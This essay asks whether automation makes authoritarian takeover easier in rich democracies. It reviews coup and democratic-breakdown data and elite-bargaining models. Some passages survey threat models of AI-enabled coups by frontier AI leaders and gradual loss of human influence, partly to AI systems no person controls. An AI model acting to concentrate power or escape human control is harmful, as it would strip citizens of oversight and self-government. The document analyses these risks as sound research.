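# Does economic automation make authoritarian takeover easier or harder in rich democracies with diverse economies?

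## What counts as an authoritarian takeover, and what would automation change?

An authoritarian takeover is the end of real electoral competition and of legal limits on rulers. Afterwards a government may still hold votes and keep its courts open, but voters cannot remove it and judges cannot stop it. Economic automation is the replacement of human labour by machines and software across the economy. It could affect takeovers because rulers have always needed soldiers to obey orders, clerks to run the offices, and employees to earn the wages that the state taxes. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have led economists and political scientists to ask what happens to democracy if machines do most of that work. They disagree even about whether it would make a takeover easier or harder in a rich democracy with many industries and many owners.

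### Three routes to a takeover

The most familiar route is a coup, a sudden and illegal seizure of the state by a small group. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used dataset, count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Their definition excludes a president who suspends the constitution to stay in power, since nobody unseats him. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this an executive coup, or self-coup, and cites Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992. Both kinds fit the broader definition of a coup, because in both a small group takes control of the state suddenly and illegally.

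The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. When plotters attempted a coup, they succeeded slightly more than half the time. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

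Executive aggrandisement is slower. An elected leader removes the checks on their power one at a time, usually by legal means. Bermeo's defining feature is that each change either goes to a vote or comes by decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the people's will. Turkey is her main example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and then passed a record number of laws. In 2010 a referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts.

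Many Turkish media outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, so their owners were rich but not independent of the government. More than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013 alone.

It is hard to say when aggrandisement becomes a takeover. Bermeo observes that gradual changes to a limited set of institutions tend to produce hybrid systems that are neither clearly democratic nor clearly authoritarian, and that this ambiguity makes democracy harder to defend. Aggrandisement can happen in rich countries too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, sees clear signs of it in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency. Carnegie is judging the direction in which the country is moving, and a country can show such signs for years while its elections remain competitive.

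The remaining route is a slow, unplanned loss of public influence through ordinary commercial and administrative decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. Automation would reduce the dependence on labour, which would also weaken people's ability to steer the institutions. Firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that did not. Tax receipts would come to depend more on the profits of AI and less on wages, so officials would have less reason to care what wage-earners think. The firms that gained would then use their money to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more automation.

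This route only partly fits the definition of a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that humans in general will lose influence, some of it to AI systems that no person controls. That would be a catastrophe, but it would be an authoritarian takeover only if some person or group ended up ruling free of elections and courts. A slow loss of public influence that stops short of this may still make a coup or executive aggrandisement easier.

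### Who might take over, and what they need today

A head of government starts with the most power, already holding an office, a budget and lawful command of the armed forces. Such a leader still needs officials to carry out orders, legislators or judges to go along, and a steady flow of revenue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can desert a leader who disappoints them.

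Military leaders have weapons but need soldiers willing to use them on fellow citizens. They also need the rest of the army not to intervene. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions were enough in several historical coups because the plotters persuaded other forces to stay out. Once in power, military leaders need civil servants and taxpayers as much as any civilian government does.

The heads of an AI company have neither troops nor legal authority. At present they depend on employees, customers, suppliers of chips and electricity, and a state that lets them operate. Their companies are also not yet large relative to the world economy; 80,000 Hours estimates that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Their power would come from controlling a chokepoint, an input that many industries need and few suppliers control, such as advanced chips or a leading AI model. *AI-enabled coups*,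 a report from the research organisation Forethought, nonetheless names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with the help of AI, even in an established democracy.

The last candidate is a coalition of wealthy owners, meaning people and firms with enough capital to fund parties, lawsuits or media, or to move their investments elsewhere. They have no force of their own, so they would need a government or an army to act for them. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the owners of capital come to support a coup against democracy as capital accumulates and automation advances. The economists assume that repression has a large fixed cost because it requires security forces trained and willing to suppress protest.

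The owners would also need to agree with one another, and they might not. In the same model, each firm automates for its own profit and ignores the small amount this adds to the risk of revolt, so firms automate more than the owners as a group would like. In the model, a state that represents the owners as a single class solves this problem. One of the main points in dispute is whether the owners of farms, banks, hospitals and data centres would act as one class.

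Each of these candidates benefits from a coordination problem among everyone else. Resistance succeeds only if many people resist at once, and nobody wants to resist alone. Acemoglu and colleagues model a revolt that succeeds if the fraction of workers who join exceeds a threshold, which represents the strength of the regime. Each worker has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the threshold and must guess what the others will do. A population can therefore submit to a government that most of its members want to remove.

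### Labour share, capital and leverage

Capital means things that someone owns and that help to produce goods, such as a bakery's oven, premises and delivery van. Suppose the bakery earns 100 pounds after paying for flour and fuel. If 60 pounds go to the staff as wages and 40 go to the owner, the labour share is 60%. For a whole country, the labour share is the part of national income that pays for work. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States, where it has been fairly stable for over a century.

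Leverage is the ability to hurt rulers or owners by withholding something they need. If bakers refuse to come in on the day before a holiday, the owner loses the best sales of the year and will probably listen to them. If the owner has a machine that bakes just as well, the bakery loses no sales when they refuse.

Unions have already used their leverage against automation itself. The journalist Dorrell describes two cases in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, and in both, employers still needed the workers who went on strike. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. American dockworkers later struck for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, and won protection against fully automated equipment instead.

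Citizens have similar leverage over the state through taxes. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in Britain. If those wages disappeared, a government would lose much or most of its revenue unless it found another source. In political science, a rentier state is one that lives mainly on income from an asset, such as oil, and collects little tax on its people's work. Some writers expect automation to push democracies toward becoming rentier states.

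Owners have leverage too. The owner of the bakery can open the next branch in another country, or not open one at all. A fall in the labour share therefore reduces workers' leverage and may increase owners' leverage.

### Democracy and the rule of law

The rule of law means general rules, enforced by independent courts, that bind the government and everyone else. Democracy means that voters can replace the government. The two usually go together in rich countries, but each can exist without the other. British Hong Kong had independent courts for decades while London appointed its governor and residents had no vote on who ruled them. In Turkey, Erdoğan won large electoral mandates while the courts grew steadily weaker.

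Business owners may value courts much more than elections, because courts protect their property from seizure by a ruler, while elections may lead to higher taxes on their profits. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, summarises the political scientist Carles Boix's account, in which elites' views of democracy depend on how much they fear redistribution. The wider the gap between rich and poor, the more the rich stand to lose from a popular vote. The threat is smaller when capital can easily leave the country, because a government that taxes it too heavily drives it away. On this reasoning, the owner of an oilfield has more to fear from voters than the owner of a software firm.

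An owner can oppose a lawless ruler without having a reason to defend elections. Anyone who argues that wealthy owners will protect democracy therefore has to show either that the rule of law would not survive without elections, or that owners believe it would not.

### Partial and full automation

Acemoglu and colleagues offer a way to define the extent of automation. They represent all the work in an economy as a line of tasks running from 0 to 1, with the easiest to automate at the start. Capital does the tasks up to some point on the line, and people do the rest. Automation is partial when that point is somewhere in the middle and full when it is at or very near the end.

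The distinction matters because it can determine whether wages rise or collapse. Dorrell cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough that people always have tasks left to do. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can perform, and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can also collapse earlier if automation outpaces the investment that would create new uses for labour. Full automation may also never arrive, for reasons unrelated to technology. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks people may prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists, or feel a moral duty to keep a person involved in medicine and politics.

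By the measures above, the rich democracies are still at the partial stage. In the United States, labour receives the larger part of income, taxes on employment fund most of the government, and strikes can still force concessions. But these measures respond slowly to automation. The labour share can hold steady while machines take over many tasks, if displaced workers find other tasks to do. It also gives little information about the order in which tasks are automated, which matters because a country that automated its army before its hospitals would face a different danger from one that did the reverse.

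Forecasts of full automation differ by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116, according to 80,000 Hours. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The heads of several AI companies expect artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within a few years.

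Metaculus forecasters' estimates are closer to those of the company heads. On one question, they predict when a developer will announce the first general AI system, with tests that include passing for human in a two-hour conversation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the community's estimate was mid-2030 in February 2025. Metaculus (July 2026) showed October 2032 in its list of AGI questions. All these dates are for when machines will be capable enough. Firms and governments would take more time to put them to work, and it is their use that would change how much firms and governments depend on people's work.

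### The two opposed claims

On one view, automation makes an authoritarian takeover easier because a ruler or small group that controls the machines no longer needs the cooperation of workers, taxpayers or soldiers, who then lose the power to resist by refusing it. Von Knebel concludes from the literature that large-scale automation of labour, with the inequality it may bring, is the greatest threat that advanced AI poses to democracies.

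The other view is that automation makes a takeover harder in a rich democracy with a diverse economy, where income and control are spread over many industries, firms and owners. Automation would give those owners more money to resist a takeover, and each would have reason to fear a ruler above the law. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but also holds that most powerful people have an interest in preventing it, because they could lose out to their rivals.

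## How often have rich democracies fallen, and did diverse economies protect them?

Very few rich democracies have fallen, and none above a certain income fell in the second half of the twentieth century. It is much less clear whether diverse economies helped protect them, because most studies have measured how rich a country was rather than how widely income and control were spread within it.

Researchers call it a breakdown when a country stops meeting their minimum standard for democracy. Breakdown is the closest equivalent in their data to an authoritarian takeover. Backsliding, or erosion, is a decline in the quality of democracy that may end in breakdown.

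### The income threshold

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, classified the governments of 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from about 1950 to 1990. They left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. They counted how many democracies fell at each level of income per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

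| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Democracies that fell | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person was $6,055 in 1975, the year before a military coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level, and none of them fell. Of the 69 democracies that were poorer, 39 fell.

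Przeworski and Limongi found good evidence that democracies survive better once they are rich, but not that growth turns dictatorships into democracies. Either could explain why wealth is common among democracies. Dictatorships lasted for years in Singapore, East Germany and Spain after those countries had become fairly rich, and dictatorships became more stable again above an income of about $6,000 per person.

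Przeworski and Limongi explain the survival of rich democracies by supposing that rival groups can either accept election results and share the country's income, or fight for a dictatorship in which the winner takes everything. Extra income is worth less to people who already have plenty, so winning is less tempting in a rich country. The fight would also destroy capital, and a rich country takes longer to recover from that loss because each additional machine or building adds less to output when there are already many. They call this explanation plausible but hard to prove. By this reasoning, a rich country with a single industry would be as well protected as one with a diverse economy.

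### Turkey, Hungary and other exceptions

The threshold had exceptions over the next few decades. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* puts Argentina's income at about $13,600 in more recent prices and counts four richer democracies that fell between 2004 and 2016, in this order: Russia, Venezuela, Thailand and Turkey. Turkey is the hardest of the four to dismiss. Some researchers would set aside Russia and Venezuela because they are large oil exporters, and Thailand is a borderline case because some datasets put its income just below Argentina's.

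In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) asked whether Turkey's breakdown was the start of a trend. They used 5,563 country-years from 1920 to 2019 and measured income excluding oil and similar rents. For an average electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century, they estimate that the chance of surviving the next twenty years is a little over one in three at an income of $1,000 per person, 60% at $5,000, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. Turkey was about 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975, so its breakdown was unlikely. The only other democracy they found that broke down above Argentina's 1975 income between 2000 and 2019 was the Maldives. Nearly three-quarters of the breakdowns in those years were in countries with less than half that income.

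The way democracies fall has also changed. Brownlee and Miao estimate that since 2000 the yearly risk of a military coup has dropped by 0.9 percentage points, while the risk of a takeover by an elected leader has risen by 0.6 points. They found no coups in democracies above the Argentine threshold. Turkey's president dismantled democracy while in office, so the remaining danger in rich countries seems to come mostly from elected leaders who expand their own power.

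How rich the richest failure was depends on whose definition of democracy one uses. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, compared several indices and found these record-holders:

- Turkey in 2018, at $19,000 per person, on an index that looks mainly at whether elections are competitive.
- Malaysia in 2014, at $22,000, on the Polity index, which scores political competition and limits on the executive.
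- Hungary in 2018, at $26,000, according to both Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, and Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that combines the judgements of country experts.

Poland also stopped being a *liberal* democracy in V-Dem's data in 2016, at $25,000, but that is a more demanding standard. Leaving out foreign occupations, Treisman found no breakdown above about $26,000.

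The $6,055 threshold is the income per person of the richest democracy that had fallen by 1990, so by definition no democracy above it had fallen by then. Any threshold set this way rises whenever a richer democracy falls. The steady decline in risk across the whole table is better evidence that wealth protects democracy, because it does not depend on one country.

### Does wealth help once decline has begun?

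*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) divides democratic survival into two stages, avoiding a serious decline and, if one begins, ending it before democracy breaks down. It counts a decline as serious if a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, first drops by at least 0.01 in a year and eventually falls by at least 0.10 in total.

"How Democracies Prevail" finds 96 episodes of substantial, sustained democratic decline in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 59 of which began after 1992. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19 ended without a breakdown of democracy. Richer democracies were less likely to enter an episode, but once one had begun, income had no detectable link with whether democracy survived. Democracies whose courts could constrain the executive were less likely to enter an episode and more likely to survive one. Legislatures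 had no significant effect on either outcome.

The result on income is uncertain because few of the 352 country-years in the second-stage analysis come from rich democracies, which seldom enter an episode. Wealth could have a moderate effect at that stage that the analysis did not detect. Even so, the income threshold gives less reason for confidence about a rich country whose democracy is already in decline.

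Brownlee and Miao's count looks far more hopeful, with 22 of 30 cases of backsliding between 2000 and 2019 not ending in breakdown. Part of the gap comes from method. Boese and colleagues can count a sudden coup as its own episode, so their list includes many democracies that collapsed without a long decline. They also set aside 12 episodes that were still under way, including the one in the United States, which Brownlee and Miao count as a survival. Hungary appears as a breakdown in one study and a survival in the other.

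*The Danger Is Real* (2022), a reply to Brownlee and Miao, argues that it was premature to count Hungary or the United States as a survivor. In their response, *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao say their critics generally agree with them that wealthy democracies endure. The critics may agree, but their objection is about timing. A democracy five years into a ten-year takeover would appear in the data as a survivor.

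Democratic backsliding also happens in rich countries. A Cornell-led study reported by Dean (2024) found it in nearly 40 countries since 1990. Half of those countries, and most of the ones with severe backsliding, were above the level of wealth at which scholars had thought democracy was safe.

### How to classify the United States

The United States is a much richer and older democracy than any that has broken down. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) concludes from historical data that a breakdown there is extremely unlikely. In the 2021 draft, Treisman fitted statistical models of how long democracies last, using income, growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and several other characteristics. He then used the models to estimate the risk for a country like the United States in the latest year with data.

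The United States' estimated risk of losing its democracy in 2018 was 0.04% a year on the Polity index, 0.07% on V-Dem's and about one in five million on the index of competitive elections. Its risk of losing Freedom House's "free" rating was 0.6% a year. On the Polity figures, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States was in 2018.

Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, with good reason, since the highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest. The models also rely mostly on factors that change slowly, such as a country's income and its number of years as a democracy. If an elected leader began to purge the courts, the estimate would barely move. Treisman calculates that the American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the Polity-based risk to match that of Chile in 1972, the year before its coup.

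The models have had some success at prediction. Treisman fitted simpler versions, using only income and the state's administrative capacity, to data up to 1999 and used them to forecast the number of breakdowns from 2000 to 2018. With Polity data, they correctly predicted 22. With V-Dem data, they predicted 19, but there were 40, so the choice of index again made a large difference.

The indices differ on the United States. Boese and colleagues, using V-Dem's data, date the start of a decline in American democracy to 2016 and treat it as unresolved in 2019. Polity's coders ruled that the country was no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman rejects that decision as inconsistent with Polity's published criteria and past practice, and leaves the case out of his list of democratic failures.

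Researchers also disagree about whether experts' judgements are reliable at all. According to *Global Challenges to Democracy*, the political scientists Little and Meng warned in 2024 that V-Dem's coders may have become stricter over time, which would make democracy appear to decline when it had not. They prefer facts that anyone can check, such as whether incumbents lose elections. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agrees that such measures show much less backsliding than experts' judgements do, and that incumbents have not become better at entrenching themselves. But election results are a late sign of trouble, because a government can weaken the courts and the press for years before anyone can tell whether it would accept defeat.

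Others think that political scientists relied too much on statistics of this kind. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories and historical research would have pointed to the risk of backsliding in Western democracies, especially the United States. Treisman's later comments are also more guarded about the present. In an ECPS interview titled *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, he cautions against deterministic accounts of how democracies erode.

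### Inequality within rich countries

Average income does not show how income is distributed. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) covers 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. It includes a country only if the limits placed on the government declined both from courts and legislatures and from voters, media and civil society. It excludes democracies that fell to coups.

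They measured inequality after taxes and benefits with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. In their simplest model, the chance that a country is undergoing erosion in a given year is 4% at Sweden's level of inequality, 8.4% at that of the United States and 31% at that of South Africa. These figures include every year of a period of erosion, which lasted nine years on average, so the chance that erosion begins in a given year is lower.

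Income per person had a weaker and less consistent effect than inequality. For a typical country, rising from the middle of the inequality ranking to the top quarter increased the predicted risk of erosion more than twice as much as falling from the middle of the income ranking to the bottom quarter. The age of a democracy gave no apparent protection. The results for inequality held up in more than 100 models, including some that compared each country only with itself at other times. The share of wealth held by the top 1% predicted erosion slightly better than any other measure.

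Treisman, by contrast, found no significant link between inequality and democratic breakdown, whether he measured inequality before or after taxes and benefits. Both findings can be right, because he studied complete breakdowns over a much longer period, when coups were common, while Rau and Stokes studied erosion by elected leaders after 1995. Inequality may help such leaders win office and attack institutions without determining whether democracy ends. Rau and Stokes suggest that it helps them by increasing resentment and partisan hostility, although inequality still predicted erosion after they accounted for polarisation.

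Their result counts against the idea that having many wealthy owners is enough to protect democracy. A country may have thousands of rich families in dozens of industries and still be very unequal. On this evidence, it would face a higher risk of democratic erosion than an equally rich but more equal country.

### Does diversity itself protect democracy?

The classic argument that diverse economies protect democracy comes from *Polyarchy* (1971), by the American political scientist Robert Dahl. "Polyarchy" is his term for the imperfect democracies that exist in practice. Dahl starts from the premise that a government is more likely to tolerate its opponents when suppressing them would hurt it more than tolerating them would. How much suppression would hurt it depends on the resources each side can use in a fight.

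Dahl distinguished two kinds of resources. One is violence, which mainly means control of the army and police. The other is economic and social rewards and punishments, such as jobs, credit, land and access to information. If the government controls every job, it can ruin a critic without arresting anyone. If the critic can work for another employer, borrow from another bank and publish in another newspaper, the threat is much weaker. Competitive politics is most likely when both kinds of resources are widely spread and least likely when the government monopolises both.

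Dahl thought that a society with many independent centres of power depended on people outside the government controlling resources that they could use against it. He considered private property unnecessary for such a society, and also insufficient, since Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany had private owners. The resources that mattered included the skills of educated workers, because an advanced economy needed their willing effort and could not get it by command alone. An automated economy might still have many owners while its workers lost this source of power.

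The Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen tried to turn the general idea into a number. His index of power resources multiplies three scores, each from 0 to 100, and divides the result by 10,000:

- **Occupations:** the average of the share of people living in towns and the share working outside agriculture.
- **Knowledge:** the average of the literacy rate and a score for the number of students in higher education.
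- **Economic control:** the share of farmland in family farms and the decentralisation of control over the rest of the economy, weighted by the size of the farming and non-farming populations.

Vanhanen multiplied the three scores because he believed that democracy needed all three kinds of dispersal, and that plenty of one could not make up for a lack of another. Scores of 80, 60 and 50 give an index of 24, but if the last score drops to 5 because a few owners control nearly everything, the index drops to 2.4. Countries that scored higher on his index tended to be more democratic.

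That correlation is weaker evidence that diverse economies protect democracy than it looks. Urban populations, literacy and university enrolment all rise with income, so two of the three scores may simply reflect how rich a country is. The score for economic control is the most relevant here, but outside farming it depended heavily on Vanhanen's own estimates. His measure of democracy was also crude. It left out the courts and multiplied the vote share of all parties except the largest by the share of the population that voted, so fragmented parties and high turnout raised a country's score.

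The index is especially uninformative about rich democracies because nearly all of them are urban and literate. It also doesn't measure chokepoints, so an economy with ten thousand firms would score well even if they all rented the same AI model from one company.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Rich democracies tend to have diverse economies, educated citizens, capable governments and old institutions all at once. To isolate the effect of diversity, a researcher would need countries that have some of these traits without the others, and there are few. The obvious examples of rich but narrow economies are oil states, which Przeworski and Limongi left out and which raise other problems. Brownlee and Miao subtract oil income, which helps by removing one kind of concentration, but their measure still doesn't distinguish an economy with three dominant companies from an equally rich one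 with three thousand.

Researchers have only partly separated the effect of income from the effects of other factors. Przeworski and Limongi controlled for the average worker's years of education and found that income still had an effect, and a much stronger one than education. Treisman could not reliably distinguish the effect of income from that of state capacity, because the two were so closely correlated (0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). The age of a democracy is just as hard to separate from income, since 73% of breakdowns on the Polity index occurred in countries that had both an income below $10,000 and less than twenty years of democracy.

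*Income and Democracy* (2009) points out that income and democracy may be linked because events long ago set some countries on a path to both. The link disappears when the paper compares each country with its own past, which removes the effect of anything about that country that stays constant. *Democracy, Development and the International System* disputes the conclusion and argues that development both encourages transitions to democracy and stabilises existing democracies, under certain conditions.

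Regional evidence is mixed too. *Level of Development and Democracy* found that income was a much worse predictor of democracy in Latin America between 1945 and 1996 than in the rest of the world. Treisman reanalysed a different study of the region, which had found no relationship between development and democratic survival. When he removed Argentina and Uruguay, he found the usual protective effect. Argentina also set the famous income threshold, so one unusual country has had a large influence on the debate.

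### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose rich democracies had gone 1,500 country-years without a breakdown. If each country-year carried the same independent risk *p*, the chance of that record would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.2%. At the 95% confidence level, the record would therefore rule out yearly risks above about 0.2%, but not risks of about 0.2% or less.

A democracy that faces a 0.2% risk of falling every year has an 18% chance of falling within a century. Among thirty such democracies, one would expect about five to fall in that time. The same calculation for the 736 country-years in Przeworski and Limongi's study gives an upper limit of 0.4% a year, or about a one-in-three chance over a century.

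These are upper limits, and the steady decline in risk as countries get richer suggests that the true risk is lower. But the 736 country-years are not fully independent, so they contain less information than 736 separate trials would. They came from only 32 democracies, most of which shared allies, trading partners and the Cold War. Each country also changed little from year to year; France in 1970 was much like France in 1969. A shock that hit all the rich democracies at once could also cause several failures close together, even after decades with none.

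### A record made with human labour

Automation could be a shock of that kind. In every country-year in these datasets, people did most of the work, so income per person reflected both how much a country produced and, roughly, how much its rulers and owners depended on skilled people to produce it. With full automation, output per person could rise far beyond the $55,000 or so that Treisman used for the United States in 2018, while the need for people's work fell toward zero. A model fitted to the old data would predict that the higher income made democracy safer.

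Whether that reading would be right depends on why wealth protected democracy. Przeworski and Limongi describe a familiar account in which modern production needs the active cooperation of employees, so rulers can no longer run a complex society by command. They doubted that this explained much about when dictatorships fall. But if the need for employees' cooperation helps rich democracies last, full automation would remove that protection.

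Their own explanation holds up better, but only in part. People who already have plenty would still gain less from seizing the rest, at least if the benefits of automation reach them. In an economy that needs workers, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to use them. But if machines could operate and build other machines, a country might replace destroyed capital much faster, and the winner of a violent struggle for power would lose less.

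Other protections do not obviously depend on labour. Boese and colleagues found that democracies did better when courts could constrain the executive, and Brownlee and Miao credit competition between parties, which gives a leader's rivals and disappointed allies a way to resist. Courts and parties would still exist in an automated economy. In the past, though, they operated in countries where a government that defied them also risked strikes, lost tax revenue and disobedient officials. No dataset yet includes a rich democracy where they lacked that support.

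## What happens to citizens' leverage when their labour is no longer needed?

If machines did nearly all the work, citizens would lose the leverage they have from being able to refuse to work, fight or staff the state. The best-known economic model of democracy implies that the rich and powerful would then have much less reason to accept elections. But the model explains how countries become democracies better than how rich democracies end, and it leaves out the period when machines do only some of the work.

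The argument starts with elites, the small group that controls most of a country's wealth, offices or weapons. In a democracy, voters can tax them and remove them from power. Elites accept democracy anyway because the alternative has usually been worse for them. People without a vote may strike or riot, soldiers may refuse to fire on them, and the disorder destroys elites' income. These threats work because elites need people to produce things and enforce orders. If that need disappeared, elites would lose little by repressing citizens.

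### Acemoglu and Robinson's model

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) tries to explain why Britain extended the vote in stages from 1832 and never took it back, while Argentina lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Its model divides a country into a rich minority and a poor majority. The rich set taxes in a dictatorship, and the poor set them in a democracy because they have more votes.

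In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can revolt against a dictatorship and the rich can mount a coup against a democracy. Both are most tempting in a recession, because turmoil then destroys less income. Rich rulers who fear a revolt could promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich will stop sharing once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing because they can then set taxes themselves. In another paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that protesters may take smaller concessions as a sign of weakness and demand more. Elites may then have to choose between repression and full democracy.

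Democracies also struggle to make credible promises. Voters who fear a coup can cut taxes, but the rich expect taxes to go back up when the economy recovers. If a coup would be very disruptive compared with the taxes it would save, the rich never attempt one. If the relative disruption is smaller, voters can keep their democracy by taxing less in bad years. If it is smaller still, no tax cut is enough, and the country swings between democracy and dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson place most members of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich democracies, in the safest group.

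The cost of democracy to the rich depends on inequality. A voter with a below-average income gains from a tax that the government pays out equally to everyone. But taxes also waste some output, for example by discouraging investment. If *t* is the tax rate and *c*(*t*) is the share of national income that it wastes, the voter's preferred rate satisfies:

*c*′(*t*) = 1 − (voter's income ÷ average income)

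Here *c*′(*t*) is the extra waste from raising the rate slightly. If the waste is *t*²/2, for example, then *c*′(*t*) is *t*. A voter who earns 80% of the average income then wants a tax rate of 20%, one who earns 62.5% wants 37.5%, and one who earns the average wants no tax.

The rich can also pay for an army that removes any threat of revolt, and they do so if it costs each of them less than democracy would. Dictatorships with middling inequality are therefore the most likely to become democracies. Where inequality is low, modest payments keep the poor from revolting, and where it is very high, the rich would rather pay for the army.

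Automation does not appear in the model, but it is easy to add. All income in the model comes from a single asset, which can represent people's skills as well as land or machines. If most people's skills lose their value, the typical voter's income falls further below the average, and that voter wants a higher tax. Automation may also make the army cheaper.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, elites earn 40 before automation. They would lose 8 to taxes under democracy, or 12 to strikes and disorder under repression. They accept democracy because it leaves them with 32 rather than 28.

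After automation, elites earn 80. The typical voter has fallen further behind and votes for a tax rate of 37.5%, which takes 30 from elites. Strikes no longer stop production, so repression costs elites only 4. Elites now keep 50 under democracy and 76 under repression, so they no longer accept democracy.

| Situation | Elites earn | Democracy takes | Repression costs | Elites keep under democracy | Elites keep under repression |
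|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 28 |
| After automation | 80 | 30 | 4 | 50 | 76 |
| Higher taxes, but repression still costly | 80 | 30 | 12 | 50 | 68 |
| Cheap repression, but taxes still low | 80 | 8 | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Cheap repression, and voters take only 3 | 80 | 3 | 4 | 77 | 76 |

Either higher taxes or cheaper repression is enough to turn elites against democracy. The increase in their income makes no difference by itself, since they only compare what they lose to taxes under democracy with what repression would cost them. Likewise, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, raising everyone's income by the same proportion does not change anyone's choice. The model therefore needs another assumption to explain why rich democracies have lasted so well.

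The cost of repression also limits how much voters can take before elites would rather repress them. This limit, a rough measure of citizens' leverage, falls from 12 before automation to 4 afterwards, or from 30% of elite income to 5%. Voters could save their democracy by taking only 3, if elites believed that they would never ask for more. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a constitution could make this promise believable, and note that the United States had constitutional restrictions on income tax until 1913. But after full automation, people who had lost their wages and owned little would have to live on that 3.

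The result also depends on repression always working. Suppose it sometimes fails and leaves elites with only 5. If they care only about their average income, they will still choose repression unless it has more than about a 37% chance of failing. If every doubling of income is worth the same to them, a 15% chance of failure is enough to deter them. Very rich elites might therefore tolerate democracy because they have so much to lose, even when repression is cheap and usually works.

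In an established democracy, elites would also have to overthrow the government first. After automation, repression would save them 26 a year, so if the coup cost them half a year's income, or 40, they would recover it in about a year and a half. Before automation, repression cost more than it saved, so they would have lost money even if the coup had cost nothing.

### Why elites needed ordinary people

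Industry may have made democracy easier for elites to accept. Tenants can divide up a landlord's estate and keep farming it, but dividing up a car factory would wreck it, so voters had less to gain from confiscation. Factories also gave workers more power to press their demands, because they brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and relied on supply chains that a strike could break. Full automation could reverse much of this. A government could hand out shares in an automated factory without stopping production, and the owners' income would look less like a reward for work. Voters might then demand more of that income while losing the ability to back their demands with strikes.

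Von Knebel separates the reasons why democracies arose from the reasons why they lasted. The reasons they arose include the need for educated workers and mass armies, since governments often widened the vote around the time of major wars. He notes a weakness in the usual argument about education. Public schools might benefit a country, and its elites as a group, after several decades, but an individual factory owner gained little from paying for them.

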